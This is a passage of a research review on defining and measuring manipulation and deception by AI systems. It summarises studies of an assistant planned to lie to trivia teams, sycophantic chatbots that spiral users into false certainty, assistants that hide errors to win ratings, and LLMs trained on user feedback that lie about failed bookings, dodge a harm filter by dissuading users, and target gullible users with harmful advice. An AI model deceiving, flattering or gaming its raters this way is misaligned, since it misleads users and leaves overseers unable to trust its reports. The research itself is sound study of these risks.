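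The main example is a repeated ultimatum game in which the deceiver exploits the victim's sound inference. A sender receives 1 unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes that senders either make random offers or start low and improve their offers after a refusal. A level 1 sender opens with a generous offer, so the receiver infers that the sender is random. Refusing a random sender gains nothing, so the receiver starts accepting any offer, and the sender cuts its offers. The low offers that follow don't correct the receiver's mistake, since a random sender is as likely to make one sequence of offers as any other. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

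A victim may still notice that something is wrong without understanding what. The paper's remedy, ℵ-IPOMDP, compares the opponent's moves and the victim's earnings with what the victim would expect from each type of opponent it can model. If none fits, the victim stops cooperating, even if this lowers its own earnings. In one version of the ultimatum game, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. However, stricter settings also made the receiver stop cooperating with senders whose offers really were random.

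In a conversation, the victim's hypotheses would be the user's ideas about the assistant, such as that it is honest, sometimes mistaken, or eager to please. The regret formula compares what the user did with what a user with better ideas would have done, a comparison missing from definitions based on preference shift. If someone who fully understood the inflammatory feed would still become agitated and click, their regret is zero. But the formula needs a payoff for every outcome and a complete description of the deeper reasoner, and a conversation about whether to leave a job, unlike a game, provides neither.

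### How accurate the human model is

In these simulations, the deceiver has an accurate model of its victim because researchers wrote both programs. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on real people using two imperfect models. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered separately, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

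For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, unknown to the students, a planning program decided in each round whether the assistant should lie. When the assistant lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong in that round.

To plan the lies, the program needed to predict how the students would share out their points. One version used a hand-written model adapted from earlier research on trust in robots. This model treats trust as a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + w₁s and 1 + w₂f, where s and f count the successes and failures a person has seen, and the weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly they react to each. If both weights are 1, average trust in an assistant that has been right seven times out of ten is 8/12, or 0.67. Three more errors lower it to 8/15, or 0.53.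 The other version used a small neural network, trained on earlier games, that predicted the points mainly based on who had been right in the current round and the previous five.

On teams left out of its training, the network predicted the points more accurately than the hand-written model, which did worse than assuming equal shares. The network's attack also lowered scores significantly more than the hand-written model's did (p < 0.05). Average scores per round fell significantly from their level before the attack in the 13 teams that faced the network (p < 0.01), but the fall in the 12 teams that faced the hand-written model was not significant (p = 0.12).

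The better human model probably explains some of this difference, but the attacks differed in other ways. The program with the hand-written model planned to the end of the game and tried to maximise the team's loss compared with having no assistant, with an extra term to discourage too many lies. The program with the network planned only five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the score.

Musaffar and colleagues gave the two programs different goals because only the hand-written model let them remove the assistant and calculate what the team would have scored without it. The network was more accurate, but it provided no baseline and doesn't show which weakness in the students' reasoning, if any, the lies exploited. A model can be good enough to plan an attack and still leave out much of what a definition of manipulation requires.

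The students may not have reasoned badly. They answered only about 40% of the questions correctly in the opening rounds, so it made sense to rely on an assistant that was right 75% of the time. They also gave its answers fewer points as it made more errors. A perfect reasoner with the same information would probably also have lost points to the first few lies.

### An agreeable chatbot and an ideal reasoner

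If manipulation requires limited reasoning, a perfect reasoner should be safe from it. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* expresses this assumption when it says that an ideal Bayesian, who always updates correctly on new evidence, should by definition be immune. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a person talking to a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear.

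The conversation concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, and the user starts out 50% sure. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a probability of 3/5 of supporting the truth and 2/5 of supporting the falsehood.
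3. The chatbot replies with a claim about one of them. With probability 1 − π it picks one at random and reports it honestly. With probability π it gives whatever reply most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot does not aim to convince her of either answer. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she ever becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They cite a 2025 measurement of 50% to 70% across several leading models as a rough guide to π in real chatbots.

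The first simulated user is naive and assumes every reply is impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds by 3/2 in favor of the answer it supports. To reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, she must hear 12 more replies for it than against it, since the threshold is odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is at most (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. Sycophancy raised the rate significantly even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, where the replies contain no information about vaccines, it reached 50%, and the user becomes certain of one answer or the other depending on which opinions she happens to voice early on.

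A chatbot that made random claims at the same rate also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every value of π above 0. Random errors don't depend on what the user has just said, so the chatbot doesn't present her own opinions back to her as evidence.

Chandra and colleagues restricted the chatbot to true facts but still let it choose which one to report. This reduced the rate of spiralling, but the rate remained significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1, because the chatbot could still select facts that supported the user's false opinion. When the user voices that opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact in its favour 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the opinion, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Most of what she hears then supports the falsehood, although all of it is true. The model's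 rules imply that this chatbot would lead at most about 15% of naive users to 99% confidence in the falsehood.

The last user, who is informed, knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it chooses a sycophantic reply, but not how often it does so. She therefore estimates π along with the answer to the question, treating every value of π as equally likely at first. This makes her much less likely to spiral. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the paper's chart of spiralling rates for informed users only goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users.

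The risk didn't disappear, however. When the chatbot could invent facts, the rate was significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from π = 0.6 upwards because the user quickly notices constant flattery. When the chatbot was limited to true facts, the rate was above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards, and the chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical signs of sycophancy than inventions do.

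### Was the user manipulated?

One can defend the link between manipulation and limited reasoning by denying that the naive user is an ideal reasoner. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved that a Bayesian's expected belief in the truth never falls below her starting belief, as long as she knows how likely each signal is in each state of the world. In their example, Alice gives a probability of 0.1 to her die being loaded so that fives come up 1/5 of the time instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, 80% of throws will still not be fives, and such a throw misleads her by lowering her belief to 0.096. But a five raises it to 0.118, so her expected belief after one throw is 0.1006, slightly above where she started.

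The naive user doesn't meet the theorem's condition because, although she calculates perfectly, she is wrong about how likely the chatbot is to give each reply. Chandra and colleagues place her in a cognitive hierarchy, one level below the sycophantic chatbot, which is one level below the informed user. In the regret formula, the naive user corresponds to the victim, the chatbot to the deceiver and the informed user to the benchmark. If a shallow model of the other party counts as limited reasoning, the naive user is a limited reasoner, and the link between manipulation and limited reasoning still holds.

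This defence makes the link almost trivial, though, because every successful lie depends on someone not knowing that it is a lie. A traveller who follows a stranger's false directions has a wrong model of the stranger, but few people would call that a weakness in the traveller's reasoning. A one-sentence warning would largely turn the naive user into the informed one, which suggests that she lacks information more than ability.

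A stricter defence is that she does reason soundly, so the chatbot misinformed her without manipulating her. On this view, the informed user who spirals was unlucky. Her expected belief in the truth, averaged over the values of π that she considers possible, doesn't fall, and by Francetich and Kreps's bound, the chance that her belief drops below 1% is at most ln 0.5 / ln 0.01, or about 15%. This defence preserves the definition, but it means that a chatbot could leave half its users certain of a falsehood without manipulating any of them.

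The alternative is to count both users as manipulated and extend the definition to cover selective evidence shown to people who reason soundly. Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to "Bayesian persuasion", a result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The test then incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. Without the test, the judge would convict nobody. The judge makes no mistake in reasoning, and a deeper reasoner with the same evidence would make the same decisions, so the regret between levels is zero.

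Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how selection alone can produce false confidence. Their user has seen some data d₀ and states a hypothesis h*, drawn from her beliefs p(h | d₀). The chatbot then shows her an example d₁ that it draws as if h* were true, while she assumes that it comes from the real world. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have stated, the probability of seeing d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀). The same sum is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, leaving

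E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Users' beliefs don't change on average. If users start by giving the truth a probability of 10%, the average probability they give it stays at 10% however long they talk. But each user grows more confident in some hypothesis, usually a false one.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to work out a rule about sets of three numbers from a chatbot's examples. The first example was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. After each example, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14 from one instructed to contradict it, and both examples fit the true rule.

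| Source of examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in confidence was large and significant. The uninstructed model behaved much like the one told to confirm. The participants had ordinary biases, so the experiment can't establish what an ideal reasoner would have done. It does show that true examples chosen to suit a person's guess can make people more confident without helping them find the answer.

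The regret formula compares the person with a better reasoner who receives the same messages. To cover these cases, a definition would have to compare how the same person responds to the chatbot's messages and to evidence chosen without regard to her opinions. A naive user talking to a chatbot that is always sycophantic has a 50% chance of becoming nearly certain of the falsehood, compared with less than 1% if she received such evidence instead.

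This definition would also count a good deal of ordinary communication as manipulation, including a barrister's closing speech and a chatbot's answer to a request for the best arguments on one side. Excluding these cases requires a further condition, such as that the person wanted to know the truth and believed the selection was impartial. Requiring intent would exclude too much, because the chatbot in the simulation does not plan to convince anyone of anything. Kenton and colleagues' benefit clause would fit better, since flattery that wins approval raises the system's reward.

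The new comparison also needs a record of what the chatbot could have mentioned but didn't. In the simulation, this is only one other fact per round, but when a real user asks a chatbot about vaccines, it includes most of the medical literature.

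## Training on user feedback

In the simulations of sycophancy, researchers set how often the chatbot flattered its user. In a real product, how often it does so depends on its training, and some developers train partly on users' approval. Recommenders trained on clicks can get more clicks by changing what people want. Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings might similarly reward it for influencing the people who rate it.

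### What the user can't see

One problem with user feedback is that people rate what they think happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training in which people judge an assistant's work after seeing only part of it. When an assistant installs software, for example, much of the work is hidden from the user, who has to guess at it.

Let s be everything that happened in a session, o what the person observed, and G(s) the session's true value to that person. The human model is a belief function B(s | o), the probability the person gives to each possible session s after observing o. The session's apparent value is then

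G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where o is what the person observes when s happens and the sum runs over every session s′ they consider possible. When people compare two sessions, they are more likely to prefer the one with the higher apparent value, following the same logit rule that Carroll and colleagues used for clicks.

Standard training assumes that people see everything, so it treats their judgements as evidence of true value, G, when they are evidence of apparent value, G_obs. With enough comparisons, it favours the policy π that maximises average apparent value, J_obs(π), rather than average true value, J(π).

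Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which people overestimate sessions under policy π, counting zero when they don't overestimate, and let E⁻(π) be the same for underestimates. Compared with a reference policy, π shows

- *deceptive inflation* if E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so that the assistant looks better by creating a falsely good impression;
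- *overjustification* if E⁻ and J are both lower, so that the assistant corrects a falsely bad impression at too high a price. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan.

They proved that when training of this kind goes wrong, it leads to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. More exactly, if the same session always produces the same observations, a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show at least one of these when compared with a policy that maximises J but not J_obs.

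This follows from the identity J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification because J is also lower.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can either stop or try to install a second program. The session is worth 11 to the user if the second installation succeeds, −4 if it visibly fails, and 1 if the assistant stops without trying. The assistant can also switch off error messages, in which case a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user also dislikes concealment.

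Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a user thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. The user would then value a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| | Success | Failure, true value | Failure, apparent value | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is better for the user, but training on the user's judgements favours hiding them. This is deceptive inflation, with E⁺ rising from 0 to 1.5. To prevent it, the user would have to think there was a more than 5/6 chance that a silent log hid a failure.

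Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop, which is worth 1, but to the user, stopping looks worth −4.4. A visible attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the user values it correctly, so training favours making the attempt even though it will probably fail.

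Neither problem would arise if the user knew the assistant's policy and updated by Bayes' rule, because J_obs would then equal J. A user who knew that the assistant always tries and always hides its errors would read every silent log as a failure. The user here has a mistaken model of the assistant, as does the naive user of the sycophantic chatbot.

Designers could try to build the user's belief function into training. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases and got the best policy in three. In the fourth, shown in the table, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so no amount of feedback can reveal how the user would value the two outcomes separately.

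The theorem concerns false impressions, not preference shift, since the user's values stay fixed. It also assumes that the assistant can't write to the user about what it did. Lang and colleagues deliberately excluded such messages, but they are normal in conversation and make deceptive inflation easier, because a chatbot can write that the installation went well without having to hide the error message.

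### Simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the incentive experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model from Meta. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, each one or two turns long, with a second language model that played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

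The algorithm Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. KTO needs only single replies marked good or bad, the form that feedback from real users usually takes, unlike methods that compare pairs of answers. The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

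| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a harmful urge, such as to gamble, drink or hurt someone | Approval of the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of it |
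| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or skipping medication | Having a good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Asks something that reveals their politics | Agreement | To endorse the user's view, however extreme |

The original model rarely did anything harmful outside action advice, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing the missing stock. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

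Not everyone who confides in a chatbot would probably reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also trained models on mixed populations in therapy talk. "Gameable" users had profiles that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings when it approved of their urges. The other users were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while treating everyone else well.

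The model learned to identify gameable users without being told who they were. In a test with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

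Such a model is hard to detect with general tests. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

### Are the ratings realistic?

Williams and colleagues accepted that parts of their set-up were unrealistic. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try something harmful don't reliably enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. They said they wanted to show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, not to measure how often it does. They also argued from the 2% result that manipulation could emerge even if only a small minority of real users gave ratings like these.

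Williams and colleagues also gave ordinary reasons to expect such a minority. People like to have their opinions confirmed, they rate a reply before they see its consequences, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may want to teach it bad behaviour. The researchers ran no trials with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

This result is a good answer to the objection that most users are sensible, but it is less convincing about how clear the signal would be in practice. The simulated minority gave consistent ratings and could be identified from their profiles or messages. Real ratings are sparse and noisy, and developers usually combine them with other rewards that may counteract them.

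### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried adding such a counterweight by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations only a little, even when the safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have overestimated the models' safety.

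They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge that removed harmful conversations before training. They tried a general question about harm, a list of principles and a five-point scale, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. The judge missed many of these nudges, although it had been told that the user couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error was deceptive. Among therapy conversations and political questions, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful ones, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline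 cases that were left.

### Feedback from real users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combination of this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

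Before the launch, automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. User approval thus misled the company twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training had worked. It's still unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

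OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Training for long-term satisfaction would help in some ways, but, as with recommenders, it would also reward the system for changing what users find satisfying.

In a cleaner test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

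| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, so a chatbot trained to earn hearts learned to say goodbye, sometimes before the user had finished. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give justified refusals low scores and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

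The random assignment makes this good causal evidence that rewarding approval changes a real chatbot's behavior and increases users' approval of it. But cheerful goodbyes are hardly manipulation, and Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's work on chatbots for entertainment and companionship. They found predicted thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They used the predictions only to help select training examples. For reinforcement learning, they relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. The goal was still to hold users' attention, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement.

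Version 12 was the exception because training had optimised the learned reward too far. A model of user preferences rated its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. A chatbot can therefore earn reward by exploiting errors in a model of human approval, without having the intended effect on people. A rising reward alone does not establish that a chatbot is manipulating anyone.

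The most direct evidence that real users reward harmful replies comes from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of coordinated persecution. In others, it wrote whole series of romantic messages for users to send.

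Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. Anthropic-style training had taught this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more harmful reply and did not reliably discourage such replies.

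These results support the assumption that Williams and colleagues had to build into their simulation. However, serious cases were rare, with about 0.076% of conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and some users may truly want to hand over their decisions. But some who had sent messages written by Claude later told it that they regretted doing so.

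### Incentives and intent

The incentive found in recommenders also appears in chatbots trained on user feedback, and over a shorter horizon. In the example of the calm user, a recommender that optimized only one step ahead never agitated anyone. Training a chatbot on single exchanges doesn't remove the incentive, because the chatbot's reply can influence the user before the user rates it.

The chatbot can also get positive feedback without changing what the user wants. Williams and colleagues call what their models did "feedback gaming" because the models exploited users' existing weaknesses, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes. The formal test for user tampering would therefore miss much of the feedback gaming. For example, a chatbot trained on one-turn conversations would learn to encourage a gambler who wants encouragement, even if its replies had no effect on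 the gambler's later preferences.

Intent is harder to establish. The booking model switched from lying to dissuasion once the filter blocked its lies, as a planner would, but the switch took place over rounds of training. The filter removed one kind of reply and the ratings favoured another, which could produce the switch without any planning by the model. Targeting vulnerable users doesn't require a plan either, because a learned association between red and encouragement is enough.

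Williams and colleagues looked for plans by asking a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. One simulated user was a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and then told him to take a small hit. It gave him sensible advice when his profile instead described him as open to other ways of coping.

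Such openly self-serving reasoning was rare. The model usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although training had never rewarded the written reasoning. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who often find good reasons for what they already want to do. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its replies. In their instructions, they had repeatedly pressed the model to find a deeper motive.

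The uncertainty matters more for definitions that require intent. The booking model's lies count as manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require it, but under Google DeepMind's they would count only if someone could show that the model meant to deceive.

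## Beliefs in place of preferences

When the booking model told users that a failed booking had gone through, it changed their beliefs about the hotel room but not their preferences. A preference vector can't represent that kind of influence, so researchers who study deception in dialogue put the listener's beliefs in the state instead. Beliefs about facts are also easier to judge than tastes, because an evaluator can check, for example, whether the room was booked.

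*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai et al., 2024) defines deception by what happens to the listener. The state in its decision process contains the world, the listener's beliefs about it, and the listener's assumptions about how the speaker behaves. The paper gives four reasons why flagging every false statement isn't enough. Speakers have to leave things out, since nobody can say everything. True statements can create a false impression. A false statement can bring a badly mistaken listener closer to the truth, as when an estate agent tells someone who thought a three-bedroom house had one bedroom that it has four. And a statement that is further from the truth can still lead the listener to a choice that suits them better.

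### Belief as a pattern of choices

Beliefs are private, and people disagree about whether software has any. One way around both problems is to define belief by behaviour alone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions that Ward and others had developed for structural causal games. These games resemble the causal influence diagrams that Kasirzadeh and Evans drew for recommenders, but they can include several decision-makers, each with its own rewards. They also specify how likely each value of a variable is, given the variables that affect it. The definitions are:

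- An agent *believes* a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
- An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- S *deceives* T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

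Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees this move, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, and separately earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

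Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it bluffs. A strong one defends anyway. Every signaller therefore defends, and the target is right to leave them alone nine times out of ten. Neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

A weak signaller's bluff meets all the conditions for deception. The target leaves the signaller alone, as it would if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller bluffs to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and earn 3 if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends regardless of what it observes.

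By the same test, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, although it has just observed this, because a behavioural definition doesn't recognise a belief that makes no difference to any choice. The definition also has no degrees of belief, so the target counts as believing that this defender is strong even though it knows that one in ten is bluffing. The target's reasoning contains no mistake, so the signaller deceives it without exploiting any weakness in that reasoning, much as the prosecutor does with the judge.

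This can be applied to a chatbot only if the user makes a decision that depends on the belief. The false booking qualifies because the user sets off for the hotel and would have stayed at home if they had seen the error message. A false claim about a medieval king doesn't qualify if the user reads it and never acts on it.

Sahbane and colleagues also tested the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues proposed for delicate states. They trained the signaller as if its move had no effect on the target's decision, and it learned to play honestly. In a second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and can earn rewards only by influencing the target's bet on what the number is. Here the same training taught the signaller nothing, because it removed the incentive to report honestly along with the incentive to mislead. A designer might treat a user's political beliefs as delicate,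 but if the designer treated all beliefs this way, the chatbot could not answer questions. Carroll and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe.

Their alternative, called shielding, checks each candidate policy and rejects it if it deceives in any situation. It found the best honest policy in both games. But the check has to go through every possible situation. The second game has six, and nobody could list all the situations that might arise in conversation.

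### A listener who believes what she hears

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) represents beliefs as probabilities. It describes the world as a list of *k* facts, φ = [φ₁, …, φₖ], each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. In its main example, a seller talks to a buyer about a house, and the facts are whether the house is big, has a garage, is in a quiet neighbourhood, has a basement and has a backyard.

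Each utterance is coded as a list of the same length, with a 1 for each fact the speaker asserts, a 0 for each one denied and a dash for each one omitted. "It has a garage but no basement" becomes [–, 1, –, 0, –]. The coding discards everything else, including tone and any arguments.

After an utterance *a*, the listener updates her belief *b* in each possible state of the world *s* by Bayes' rule:

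b_new(s) ∝ π̂(a | s) × b_old(s).

Here π̂ is her model of the speaker, meaning how likely she thinks the speaker would be to say *a* if *s* were true. The naive listener assumes that whenever the speaker addresses a fact, the statement is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If she gives a fact probability *p* and the speaker asserts it, her new probability is

(1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

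When ε is 0.05, an assertion raises the listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.95, or from 0.1 to 0.68. If the speaker omits a fact, the listener's belief in it does not change.

Like the naive user of the sycophantic chatbot, this listener reasons correctly from a wrong model of the speaker. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) assumes a similar listener, a "credulous, rational recipient". Using a fixed listener helps because a liar's score then doesn't depend on who is listening. But most house buyers expect sellers to exaggerate, so a model of a naive buyer will overestimate how much a seller's praise influences a real one.

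### Movement and misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues use two measures of what happens to the listener. Deceptive regret is the average amount by which her beliefs move per utterance:

(1/n) Σ ‖bₜ − bₜ₋₁‖,

where *n* is the number of the speaker's utterances, bₜ is the list of her beliefs after utterance *t*, and the bars mean adding up the differences across all the facts. Belief misalignment is the distance between her beliefs and the truth, ‖φ − b‖. The speaker's score is the growth in this distance per utterance:

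(1/n) (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖).

Suppose three facts are true, the listener gives each a probability of 0.5, and ε is 0.05. Her beliefs start at a distance of 1.5 from the truth. The table shows what happens after a single utterance.

| Speaker | Beliefs afterwards | Total movement | Distance from truth | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth about all three | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.15 | −1.35 |
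| Lies about all three | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.35 | 2.85 | +1.35 |
| Tells the truth about two, lies about one | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.05 | −0.45 |
| Tells the truth about one, omits two | 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.05 | −0.45 |

Deceptive regret can't distinguish the honest speaker from the liar, because both move the listener by 1.35. Misalignment can, since it is 0.15 for the honest speaker and 2.85 for the liar. But because misalignment weights every fact equally, the third speaker counts as helpful overall, even if their one lie was that the roof doesn't leak.

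The 2024 paper instead defined "regret" as the reward the listener lost by acting on what the speaker had said rather than on her earlier beliefs, so a lie about the roof could count for more than a lie about the curtains. In a study with 50 participants, Abdulhai and colleagues compared ratings of deceptiveness with two measures, one based on the listener's practical outcomes and the other on the accuracy of her beliefs. For conversations about a house, the ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the outcome measure, 0.67 with the belief measure and 0.70 with the two combined. The correlation with the combined measure was lower for small talk between colleagues (0.48) and advice on nutrition (0.37).

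### Four simulated conversations

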